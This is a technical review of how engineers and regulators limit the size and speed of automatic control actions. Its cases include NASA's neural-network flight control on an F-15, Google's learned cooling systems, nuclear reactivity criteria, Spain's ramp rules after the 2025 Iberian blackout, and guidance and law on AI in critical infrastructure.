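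A policy that learns from records also needs data from the range it will use, which records of a single fixed plan do not provide. Engineers can collect this data before training by running plans of 38, 40 and 42 seconds on different days. The records then cover ±2 seconds, but only for the traffic on those days.

When the controller relies on a simplified model, the right limit also depends on the range over which that model stays accurate. *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control* (Dong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) models voltage as a linear function of power, with an error bound that depends on the distance from the operating point where the model was fitted. In smooth systems generally, the error of such a model grows roughly with the square of that distance, so doubling δ can quadruple the error.

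These considerations set only an upper limit on δ, which must also be large enough to be useful. Liu and colleagues tried ten ranges, from a tenth of the original action range up to its full width. As the range widened, performance first improved, because a very narrow range could not reach the best action, and then declined as learning became harder. The best width was about 60% of the original on the two smaller networks and 30% on the largest. The largest network had the most accurate baseline model, so its baseline may have needed less correction, although the networks differed in other ways. If this explains the narrower best range, improving the baseline is one way to make a small δ sufficient.

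A search of this kind finds the limit that gives the best average performance in a simulator, which may allow larger disturbances than neighbours can absorb. If performance peaks with a limit of 6 seconds but the road between the junctions allows only 2, the signals should use 2.

### Widening the limit in stages

Engineers may not know in advance how well a controller will perform, so they can start with a small δ and increase it after a period of monitored operation. Krasowski and colleagues describe related methods that start from a cautious set of safe states and extend it with experience. They class these methods as probabilistic because unsafe actions may occasionally occur. Operating experience with δ = 2 is likewise evidence only about δ = 2, since trouble may begin just beyond the largest change tried so far, as the F-14 crew found.

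During each stage, it is useful to record how often the correction reaches the limit, and in which direction. If it rarely does, widening the limit will achieve little. If the correction is at +2 seconds in most evening cycles, the evening plan is probably out of date, and engineers should consider changing the plan before widening the limit. If it alternates between +2 and −2, the controller may be oscillating with its neighbours, in which case a larger δ would make the oscillation larger.

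The effect of widening a limit depends on how the limit is enforced. Suppose a policy has a built-in limit, so that its output is δ times a number between −1 and 1. Raising δ from 2 to 3 seconds without retraining makes every correction 50% larger, including the small ones. In the example with ten controllers, an individual gain of 0.15 gave a stable total of 1.5. Increasing each gain by half raises the total to 2.25, above the threshold of 2, so small errors would grow until the corrections reached the new limit. Widening a clip changes only the corrections that the old limit cut off, so the response to small errors stays the same.

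Retraining for each new limit avoids this rescaling, but it produces a new policy, and neighbouring controllers that were trained with the old one may respond badly. Widening the limit at one junction at a time at least lets engineers see where a problem started. Before each increase, they need to repeat the worst-case calculation, because good average results do not change how fast the road can fill.

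### Moving the baseline

If the correction is always at the same end of its range, it seems natural to make the corrected green the new plan and allow adjustments around that. Each such move weakens the original guarantee. If the new plan lies within δ of the old one, greens can lie up to 2δ from the original plan. After *m* moves,

|*a* − *b*₀| ≤ (*m* + 1)δ

where *b*₀ is the original plan. Suppose a program resets the plan every month to the average green of the previous month. If the learned controller always chooses the longest green allowed, the plan rises from 40 seconds to 70 in six months, and greens can then reach 75. The controller has obeyed a 5-second limit throughout. Neighbours that trained with greens of 35 to 45 seconds now face greens of 65 to 75.

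SCOOT's stored timings drift in the same way, but faster. Over long periods, a deviation limit whose baseline moves automatically acts like a rate limit, so it also needs an outer bound. If engineers require every new plan to stay within 10 seconds of the original, the greens can never differ from the original by more than 15 seconds, however often the plan moves.

Shrinking the limit at every move also keeps the total departure bounded. Liu and colleagues' second correction is a move of this kind, since its baseline is the output of the first. If the limit started at 5 seconds and halved at each move, the total departure would always stay below 10 seconds. This suits gradual refinement but not a lasting change in traffic, because the controller can adjust less with every move.

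If a controller recalculates its baseline at every step, its neighbours can predict even less about its actions. In Liu and colleagues' design, the inverter's output stays within δ of the model-based action, but that action can change a lot when clouds pass or demand jumps. A neighbour could predict the range only if it had the same model and measurements, which it lacks under decentralised execution. For the range to be predictable, the baseline controller needs its own limit on change per step, or a rule that depends only on something all controllers share, such as the time of day.

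Moving the baseline can still improve accuracy. Dong and colleagues refit their straight-line model around the latest operating point, because a model fitted around an old one may no longer be valid. In simulation, their controller adapted quickly to changes in demand. But refitting the model need not move the limit. Traffic engineers could update the model every cycle and still keep each green within 5 seconds of a plan that only they can change. When they change the plan, they can repeat the worst-case calculation and retrain the neighbouring policies for the new range.

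## How have engineers justified running a limited learned controller on a real system?

Engineers who put a learned controller on a real system have to set its limits before they know how it will behave there. NASA faced this problem when it flew neural networks on a fighter aircraft in 2006, as did Google and its AI company DeepMind when they let learned controllers run data centre cooling. They all argued, in much the same way, that the limits bound the worst command the learned controller can send, that a monitor has time to notice a fault, and that a conventional controller with a good record can take over.

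### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, tested on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. A controller based on a simple model of the aircraft turned the pilot's stick movements into commands, and three small neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes neural networks that kept learning in flight. Eighty times a second, each network compared the aircraft's response with the intended one and adjusted its weights (the numbers that multiply its inputs) to shrink the difference. Errors below a threshold, called a dead zone, had no effect, so that the networks would not constantly adapt to trivial ones. The engineers also capped the size of the weights.

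The main flight computers had four parallel channels, so they could survive a fault in one. The networks ran on a single processor with no backup, which made the system simpler but riskier, according to *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009). The worst case Larson and colleagues considered was a hardover, in which a faulty command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. This could overload the airframe. The pilot required that switching the networks off should never change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

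NASA's first safety monitor checked the aircraft's motion. If its speed, height, angle or acceleration left a permitted range, the monitor switched the networks off and returned control to the conventional control laws. This did not work well enough. After a simulated hardover in pitch, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the trip level, so the monitor did not respond.

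### The floating limiter

NASA therefore added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checks the networks' commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It places a window around each command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. The window keeps recentring itself on the command, but it drifts slowly, so a command that moves far in one direction soon reaches the edge. Then:

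1. The limiter holds the command at the edge, so the command can grow only as fast as the window drifts.
2. The network stops learning, and a counter starts.
3. If the command is still at the edge when the counter runs out, the limiter switches the networks off and the conventional control laws take over.

A command outside a fixed outer range switches the networks off at once.

Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give a formula for the upper edge at each step:

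upper edge = min(*s* + *w*, previous upper edge + *r* · *h*)

*s* is the network's command, *w* is half the width of the window, *r* is the drift rate and *h* is the time between steps. The lower edge works the same way in the other direction. The table gives the main roll and pitch settings that Larson and colleagues list. The commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared.

| Setting | Roll | Pitch |
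|---|---|---|
| Half the width of the window | 200 | 52 |
| Drift per second before any failure | 1 | 1 |
| Drift per second during the 3 seconds after a failure* | 150 | 50 |
| Drift per second after that* | 500 | 90 |
| Outer range | 775 | 300 |
| Time at the edge before disengagement (seconds) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

*For a tail surface frozen in its normal position.

Suppose the pitch command is steady at zero, with no earlier failure, and a fault suddenly raises it to 250. The limiter immediately passes 52. Its upper limit rises by only 0.1 over the next tenth of a second, and then the networks disengage. The aircraft therefore receives about a fifth of the faulty command for a tenth of a second.

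A fault that raised the command by only 1 per second would never reach the edge of the window, because the window would move with the command. The command would reach 300 after five minutes. Napolitano and colleagues added the outer range to stop such a slow rise from continuing without end. The outer range is a deviation limit, because it caps the correction to the baseline controller.

An ordinary rate limit strict enough to stop a hardover would also delay every quick correction, and such delays can feed an oscillation, as in the Gripen crash. The floating limiter delayed only large movements in one direction, but this still meant that the pilot could pull the stick back no faster than the window drifted. Larson and colleagues considered this a reasonable compromise because it allowed normal manoeuvres such as steadily tightening turns.

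The settings also relied on knowing the failure in advance. Engineers triggered the failures themselves, so they could choose drift rates for each type and size. With real damage, the system would have to identify the failure first or use wide settings all the time.

### Testing the limiter before flight

Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the load on any part of the aircraft exceeded 80% of its design limit, they did not fly that test unless further analysis cleared it. In one simulated case, a hardover without the limiter produced 11 g and more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage, while the peak with the limiter was about 2.5 g. The limiter was sometimes too sensitive, and with the largest failures it could switch the networks off almost as soon as they engaged.

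Napolitano and colleagues studied 36 signals for their monitor and found that any of them might be the first to reveal a fault. They still cut the number to six, three tracking errors and three network outputs, to make the monitor simpler to validate. They expected tighter settings to make up for the slower detection but also to cause more false alarms.

### What happened in flight

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, 2006) reports that the limiter caused no needless disengagements during normal flying but switched the system off a few times during aggressive flying. Pilots also disengaged the system on purpose in turns and rolls, and the aircraft hardly reacted. Structural loads mostly stayed below 70% of the design limit, with a few peaks of up to 84% on the ailerons.

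It was less clear that the networks helped. In one series of tests, the computer froze the left half of the horizontal tail, which helps control both pitch and roll. Two pilots then tried to hold a precise position beside another aircraft. They rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). They also rated the tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections sustain or increase the swing they are meant to stop, again with higher numbers being worse. Where two numbers appear, the pilot rated pitch and roll separately.

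| Tail frozen at | Pilot | Handling, networks off | Handling, networks on | Oscillation, networks off | Oscillation, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4, then 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 4 | 2 pitch, 4 roll |
| 2° away | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2° away | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 5 roll |
| 4° away | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4° away | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 2 roll |

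With the tail 2° away, pilot A felt that the aircraft handled much like an undamaged one, and the networks cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. Pilot B encountered a roll oscillation in two of three cases. The pilots had also adapted to the failures, which left less for the networks to improve. Without the networks, pilot A gave the first case a handling rating of 5 on an earlier flight but 3 on the next.

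### Did the limits cause the oscillation?

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded at the end of each formation task into a linear model of the aircraft. The model showed an abnormal roll response in exactly the two cases where pilot B had encountered the oscillation. A linear model cannot represent the floating limiter, which holds a command at the edge of a window, so the limiter is not needed to explain the oscillation.

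The largest contribution came from a weight in the pitch network that fed roll commands into pitch. Setting this weight to zero in the model made the roll response more normal, but brought back pitch motion that the weight had suppressed. Increasing the magnitude of a weight in the roll network from 0.15 to 0.5, the most its cap allowed, worked better. It restored the intended roll response with no apparent drawback.

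The dead zone kept the roll network from learning, because the roll errors stayed below the threshold even during the oscillation. A protective setting therefore played a part, but it limited learning rather than the size or speed of the commands. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone, but warn that the system must not become too sensitive. They also found that one pitch weight had reached its cap, and suggest that a higher cap might have improved pitch control.

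### Learned cooling in data centres

Overheating can slow or damage servers, but it develops more slowly than a hardover. From 2016, Google used a system that only recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and staff carried them out. The operators found that this took too much effort, so Google let the system control the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

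Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different actions would affect the data centre's energy use and temperature. The program discards actions that have uncertain predictions or would break the operators' safety constraints, then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checks the command against a second set of constraints. If the learned system breaks a constraint or an operator intervenes, conventional rules take over smoothly to avoid sudden changes.

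At launch, the cooling used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than in the past, and nine months later about 30% less. This is a comparison with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of it. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, gave up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. They do not put a figure on the lost savings. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may instead use a predictive model to plan its actions. Either way, it relies on learned predictions.)

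Another Google experiment controlled the fans and water valves that cool a server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used both a fixed range and a cap on the change between steps 30 seconds apart:

*u_t* = max(*u*_min, min(*u*_max, *u_(t−1)* + δ · tanh(*z*)))

Here *u* is a fan speed or valve opening. Like Liao and colleagues' formula for robots, this one satisfies both limits for any value of *z*. The range came from records of past operation. Without such records, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. They capped each change because large changes may wear out the hardware, not because such changes might surprise an operator or another controller.

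The learned system first varied the fans and valves at random within these limits for three hours to learn how the floor responded. A controller trained instead on a week of records from the conventional controllers, 56 times as much data, cost 7% more to run. The conventional controllers had varied the fans and valves too little to show what each one did. A limit that keeps a learned controller very close to normal operation could cause the same problem.

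Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor. They say a precise figure needs longer tests, because they had only about a day of data for each version of the learned controller and a week for the conventional ones. The conventional controllers were cheaper to run when the servers were lightly loaded and the cooling water was cold.

### What the restrictions cost

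The strongest test took place outside data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) adapted Google's method to chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning, at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and the conventional one ran on alternate days for three months at each site. In hours with similar weather and demand, the learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, although engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand.

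Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Each setting could change only by a limited amount from its last value, and most candidates were close to that value, so the program could make fine adjustments as well as occasional larger ones. It removed any combination that broke one of 59 constraints on the settings, or that it predicted would break one of 24 constraints on the results, such as temperatures and flow rates. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, because the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and each choice therefore had lasting effects.

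The facility managers had never had to write down their constraints so precisely, and some of the constraints conflicted. At times they left no permitted combination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how the system hands control back to the conventional rules when no action is safe. In other cases, the constraints stopped the learned controller from doing something useful that the conventional controller did. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, to relax those constraints. The trials were too short to compare versions with different constraints, so they do not show how much each restriction increased energy use.

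*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates from one data centre's records that better settings could have saved at most about 82.1 megawatt-hours of cooling energy in 2023. The estimate falls to 13.4 megawatt-hours, about a sixth, when it includes only changes that passed a stricter set of review filters. This gives a rough idea of how much caution can reduce savings, but nobody tried the changes on the plant. The filters also differ from a cap on each step, so the ratio does not apply to other limits.

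### Is the worst command bounded?

NASA and Google both placed a check outside the learned program. The floating limiter ran on the F-15's four-channel flight computers, and the local control system at each Google data centre checked commands from the cloud. A fault in the learned program therefore could not remove the limit. If the network and the limiter had shared a processor, one fault could have disabled both.

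Limiting a controller's commands does not by itself limit the harm they can cause. NASA needed a simulator to translate commands into loads on the airframe, and the simulator was not always accurate. Engineers had to adjust the loads model after comparing it with measurements. One type of simulated failure also turned out milder in flight than predicted, which made the aircraft easier to fly than expected, but an error in the other direction would have reduced the safety margin.

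Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 constraints on settings, because the program checked each command against them before sending it. The 24 constraints on results held only if the predictions were right. Both the learned and the conventional controller sometimes broke these constraints on results, partly because engineers had set some of them too tightly.

The F-15's roll oscillation shows another gap. The limiter would have stopped a hardover, but it had no rule against a moderate, badly timed correction that made the aircraft harder to fly.

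### Does the monitor have time?

A monitor has to trip early enough for the fallback to take effect in time. For example, if the road between two junctions has room for 40 extra cars and can gain ten per cycle, and staff need two cycles to respond, the alarm has to sound by the time 20 extra cars are there, because another 20 could arrive before the response.

NASA's first monitor tripped too late, and the acceleration rose by another 4.5 g afterwards. The floating limiter solved this by reacting to the command before the aircraft had responded, and by holding the command back while the counter ran. Cooling systems allow more time, but Lazic and colleagues note that temperatures along the server racks respond slowly to the controls. An alarm based on temperature alone may therefore sound well after the mistake.

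A monitor also has to detect the fault. The floating limiter checked for a command that kept pushing in one direction. According to Napolitano and colleagues, the counter returns to zero if the command reverses before time runs out. An oscillation that stays inside the window never starts the counter. The pilot noticed the F-15's roll oscillation, and the networks apparently stayed on until the end of the task, since Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used the network weights from that point.

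Engineers can check for false alarms before they let a controller act on the real system. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid cooling, proposes testing a controller with safety rules in simulation, then with real hardware, and then in "shadow mode" at a working data centre. In shadow mode, the controller receives live measurements and calculates commands, but the plant does not carry them out. Engineers can therefore measure how often a monitor would trip on ordinary data, but they cannot detect an oscillation between the controller and the plant, because the commands have no effect.

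### Can the fallback resume control?

Pilots tested the F-15's fallback to its conventional control laws many times in flight, and the handover was gentle. But switching the networks off also ended the simulated failure, so the conventional laws always took over a healthy aircraft. Bomben and colleagues did not try larger failures, because an unexpected return to normal control would have been too abrupt.

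If the damage were real, the conventional control laws would take over an aircraft with its tail frozen in place, which is the situation the networks were supposed to help with. The conventional laws' good record on undamaged aircraft would be little evidence that they could control a damaged one. Being able to switch back to them was a good reason to allow the flight tests, but it does not justify relying on the networks in an emergency.

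The cooling systems had a better-tested fallback, because the conventional rules had run the same plants before and took over every other day in the trials by Luo and colleagues. But a fallback starts from the state that the learned controller leaves behind. Luo and colleagues left the first two hours after each handover out of their analysis because the previous controller's effects could linger. If a learned controller switches off a chiller just before a handover, and the fallback must obey the same two-hour rule, the building may be short of cooling until the rule allows a restart.

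The fallback for Wu and colleagues' traffic signals is weaker in another way, because a fixed signal plan does not respond to the queue, whereas conventional flight control measures the aircraft's motion and corrects it. Returning to the plan can stop a queue from growing without clearing it, as the example of the road between two junctions showed.

### What changes with many controllers

NASA used one aircraft, monitored throughout by a pilot and a control room. Google's server-floor system set all the fans and valves together, so neither case tests many learned controllers acting without communicating.

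The F-15 comes closest to a decentralised system because it had three networks that learned at the same time, each with its own limits. The oscillation arose from the interaction between the networks. A weight in the pitch network disturbed the roll response, and the roll network did not correct it because the errors were inside its dead zone. This happened even though the networks received some of one another's signals, which fully decentralised controllers would not.

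Each air-handling unit on Google's server floor originally had its own conventional controller. Lazic and colleagues explain that some units could end up doing little while others ran at full capacity to compensate, even though every controller was working as designed. Google used an extra software layer to rebalance them. The learned system avoided the problem by choosing all the settings jointly, and Lazic and colleagues attribute part of the potential saving to this. Their result therefore supports using a limited central controller, but doesn't show that limited independent controllers would work. Central control also needs care when equipment responds at different speeds. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes systems that schedule computing work and control airflow together, using a separate timescale for each.

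All three parts of the safety argument become weaker as the number of controllers grows. The bounds add up, as in the example with ten controllers, and a monitor that checks only its own controller's command may detect nothing unusual. Someone has to monitor the quantity the controllers share, such as the number of cars on a road or the voltage on a line, and be able to switch off several of them at once.

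In a large system, at least one controller may also be in fallback much of the time, even if each controller rarely needs it. If each of 100 controllers spends 1% of its time in fallback, independently of the others, all 100 run their learned policies at once only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The rest of the time, at least one controller is behaving differently from the partners the others may have trained with. Training therefore has to include neighbours in fallback.

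The handovers also will not always be independent, because a heatwave, a faulty software update or a lost data link could trip many monitors at once. If ten controllers each drop a correction of δ in the same direction, the system receives a jump of 10δ. Handing over one controller at a time would split the jump into smaller steps but leave some of the suspect controllers running for longer.

NASA's method of testing for hardovers is also hard to extend. Testing one faulty network at 40 possible starting times took 40 simulations. If any combination of ten controllers could fail at the same moment, the same manoeuvre would need about 41,000 simulations. With 100 controllers, there would be more than 10^30 combinations. Engineers would have to test a sample of them, or prove a condition that covers them all, as the slope condition does for inverters under its assumptions.

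## What do the rules for critical infrastructure say about fast automatic changes?

NASA and Google chose their own limits, but operators of nuclear reactors and national grids have less freedom because regulators restrict how much or how fast some of their equipment may change. These restrictions apply whether or not a controller has learned its behaviour.

### Amount and rate in a nuclear reactor

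Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from a steady chain reaction. At zero the power holds steady, and above zero it rises. Operators adjust reactivity partly with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pulling a rod out of the core raises reactivity.

US nuclear reactors must meet general design criteria set out in federal regulations (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A). According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, Criterion 28 requires limits on "the potential amount and rate of reactivity increase". These limits must ensure that a postulated accident neither damages the boundary that contains the reactor's coolant nor seriously impairs the cooling of the core.

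This criterion covers both the size and speed of changes but sets no numerical limits, so designers have to derive them from the harm to be prevented. The word "potential" means that the limits apply to what the equipment could do in an accident, not to what anyone intends it to do.

A review plan from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires applicants to supply the rod patterns expected during a fuel cycle and the allowable deviations from them, for instance when a rod is stuck. Applicants must also give the largest effect of each rod or group of rods at each position, and the fastest rate at which withdrawing rods can raise reactivity. They have to justify the rates they use in their accident analysis, by experiment or by other means.

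The expected pattern resembles a baseline plan with a deviation limit around it, but most of the effort goes into converting rod movements into reactivity. A rod moving at constant speed raises reactivity twice as fast in a region where each centimetre of movement has twice the effect, so a cap on rod speed is not enough to determine how fast reactivity rises.

A design that meets Criterion 28's limits on the amount and rate of reactivity increase must also satisfy Criteria 11 and 12 of NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A*. Criterion 11 requires the core's own prompt feedback to tend to counteract a rapid increase in reactivity, and Criterion 12 deals separately with power oscillations. Similarly, capping each correction did not stop the swing in the example with ten controllers.

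### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe on the European power system in over 20 years. It was also the first caused by excessive voltage.

The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the last half-minute before the Iberian grid collapsed. Within 20 seconds, three groups of mostly wind and solar plants with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts disconnected. Two seconds later the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds after that its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Many of the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage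 down, so each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to protect the grid, could not stop the collapse, and it tends to raise the voltage further.

Rapid changes in output contributed because many renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. Suppose a solar plant absorbs 20 megavars while generating 100 megawatts. If its owner cuts output to 50 megawatts, the plant absorbs only 10 megavars, and the voltage nearby rises, even if it was already too high. When the cut takes seconds, so does the rise in voltage. The panel found that output sometimes changed about as abruptly as when equipment is switched in or out, in the case of generators without ramp limits. (A ramp limit is the power industry's name for a rate limit on output.)

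The panel blamed the blackout on several causes. Conventional generators controlled voltage less effectively than the system needed. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, close to the level at which plants disconnect, whereas Portugal's limit was 420. Staff manually connected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations on the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage.

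Ramp limits could have helped with only part of this. The voltage had varied markedly since 10:30, and slower changes in output might have made it steadier and given staff more time to switch reactors. But in the final cascade, plants disconnected to protect themselves. A ramp limit restricts a plant's planned changes, not the sudden drop in output when it trips. The briefing does not estimate how much difference ramp limits would have made.

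### Spain's ramp rules

Five months later the problem returned in a milder form. CNMC's *Resolución de 20 de octubre de 2025* (2025), from Spain's markets and competition regulator, records that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reported two weeks of rapid voltage variations in late September. The voltage had stayed within its permitted range throughout, but Red Eléctrica feared that the variations could disconnect generators or customers and destabilise the grid.

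It traced the variations to abrupt changes in plants' schedules and to slow voltage control at some conventional generators. Plants connected through power electronics can change output within seconds, almost in a single step. Trading in quarter-hour blocks, introduced during 2025, made large changes more likely. If many plants respond to the same price at the same quarter hour, they resemble the ARPANET nodes that all switched routes after the same report, even if none of the plants uses a learned controller.

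Red Eléctrica already had the legal means to slow them down. An order from 2020, Orden TED/749/2020, requires larger plants to be able to limit how fast their output rises or falls. The grid operator sets the limit as a maximum percentage of the plant's capacity over 15 minutes. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) quotes the clause, which can be written as

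|*P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 15 min)| ≤ *p* · *P*_max

where *P* is the plant's output, *P*_max its capacity and *p* the permitted percentage. The order itself leaves *p* open. It creates a capability and a power to impose a limit, and a plant has an actual ramp limit only once the grid operator sets one. (The ministry amended the order in February 2026 through Ministerio para la Transición Ecológica y el Reto Demográfico's *Orden TED/82/2026* (2026). The regulator was still citing the ramp clause a month later.)

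If *p* is 30%, a 100-megawatt plant may change its output by up to 30 megawatts in 15 minutes. Taken literally, the formula would allow the plant to make the whole change in the first few seconds, so the operator also has to specify how the change is spread over time. The limit applies to each plant separately, so a hundred such plants can together change by 3,000 megawatts in 15 minutes. Each plant can go from full output to none in about an hour.

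Spain has extended its ramp requirements in stages:

| Date | Who had to change gradually | What had to change gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Renewable, cogeneration and waste plants covered by the 2020 order | Output, when the schedule changes |
| 20 October 2025 | All plants approved for secondary regulation, as a temporary measure | Output, following a schedule with built-in ramps |
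| 19 January 2026 | The same plants, with a review within a year | The same |
| 30 June 2026 | Plants that follow voltage or reactive-power targets in real time | Response to a new target |

Plants approved for secondary regulation, the service that automatically brings the grid's frequency back to normal, now have to follow the ramped schedule even when they are not providing that service. This brought in plants that the 2020 order did not cover. That mattered because plants built before the order account for about 25 gigawatts of the renewable, cogeneration and waste capacity connected to the mainland transmission grid, compared with 28 for newer plants.

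The measure for secondary regulation combines a plan with a rate limit on the plan. A neighbour that knew the plan could predict the plant's output throughout a change. The percentage in the 2020 order would not be enough on its own to make that prediction.

### What the ramps cost and whether they worked

According to CNMC's *Resolución por la que se modifican los procedimientos de operación eléctricos* (2026), generators objected that wind and solar plants would have to waste energy to keep to the schedule, without being paid for it in periods when they provided no service. They also warned that plants might leave the service or charge more for it. Some asked for ramps only when and where the grid needed them. The regulator saw merit in looking at such alternatives but judged that they would take too long to introduce.

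Weather also limits what a ramp rule can achieve. Without storage, a solar plant cannot slow the drop in its output when a cloud arrives, though it can slow the rise when the sun comes out by wasting some energy. The 2020 order takes into account how much sun or wind is available, and the regulator wants to examine how ramps should work when sun or wind runs short.

Red Eléctrica's data showed that by January the abrupt variations of September had not returned. The regulator had found no rise in the costs it was monitoring and no harm to the market, but it warned that the weather might have contributed to both results. It had made the October measures temporary partly because the variations might be seasonal, with low demand and strong sunshine in early autumn. Several measures also took effect at about the same time, and no part of the grid was left without them for comparison. The record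 is consistent with ramp limits being useful, but it is weak evidence of how much they helped.

The regulator considers ramp limits most effective in combination with other measures, and the best option it identified was to require ramps from every plant and replace fixed power factors with dynamic voltage control, in which the plant responds to the voltage. Older plants would need investment in new equipment. In the meantime, plants that qualify to follow real-time targets receive more favourable ramp terms and priority when the operator decides which plants may generate. By mid-January, 334 plants had applied, 77 had taken the tests and 35 had passed.

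That exchange is relevant to learned controllers. A ramp limit slows the disturbance a plant causes, and the tests check whether the plant can help correct one. Spain relaxes the limit somewhat for plants that show they can help, so the limit is partly a substitute for voltage control that a plant does not yet provide.

### Rules on response and on voltage

Spain also changed how sharply conventional generators must respond to voltage changes. In the basic voltage service, the operator had set a target band of 400 to 405 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid. When the voltage moved rapidly across this narrow band, generators had to change their reactive power abruptly, which could age their machines prematurely. The operator widened the band to 390 to 410 kilovolts and let generators respond in proportion to the voltage within it.

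The new band is four times as wide, so a generator that spreads the same range of reactive power across it has a response a quarter as steep. The size of its largest response can stay the same. This makes the change more like the slope condition for learned inverters than like a cap.

Existing rules set the highest and lowest permitted voltages, and the September variations stayed within both limits. Red Eléctrica has proposed a further criterion for how fast the voltage changes, d*V*/d*t*, with numerical thresholds and regular monitoring at representative points on the grid. The regulator agrees that someone has to define how much volatility is acceptable. Such a criterion would apply to the combined effect of all the plants, so it could reveal trouble even when every plant obeyed its own ramp limit.

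The most recent change, in CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026), is also the most direct limit on an automatic response. It requires a plant that receives a new voltage or reactive-power target to move towards it gradually. The requirement was already in the operator's technical specification, and the regulator moved it into the formal procedure because of its importance. The regulator did not change how the operator checks the service, so passing that check does not necessarily show that a plant moved gradually. An operator who wanted to prove this would need separate records.

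### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and signals. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a co-author, describes it as practical information for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure (NCSC, 2025). The guidance is advice, so following it does not by itself fulfil an operator's legal duties.

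One of two risks in the introduction on the CISA guidance's web page that are relevant to a controller whose changes are capped is that models of a process drift over time. For example, an inverter's safe slope may change when the utility reroutes a line, while the cap on the inverter's corrections stays the same.

The other is that AI may lead to safety processes being bypassed. A deviation limit protects the system only if every command passes through it. If a maintenance program can write a green time straight to the signal cabinet, the limit in the normal path does not constrain that command.

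CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) lists understanding the risks and potential effects of bringing AI into such systems as the first of the guidance's four principles. That is a reason to study a controller before connecting it, but not a reason to choose a limit of 5 seconds over one of 15. Neither this principle nor the two risks limit the size or speed of a command, and an operator should not cite them as if they did.

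### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The same text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property.

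For high-risk systems, the 2024 text requires among other things:

- a risk management process that identifies foreseeable risks and reduces them;
- testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider defines beforehand;
- human oversight, including a way to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state;
- suitable accuracy and robustness, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans.

None of these duties sets a maximum size or speed for an automatic action. A provider could reduce risk with a deviation limit or by some other means. The Act is closer to Criterion 28, which requires justification, than to Spain's percentage per 15 minutes, although Criterion 28, unlike the Act, requires a limit on amount and rate.

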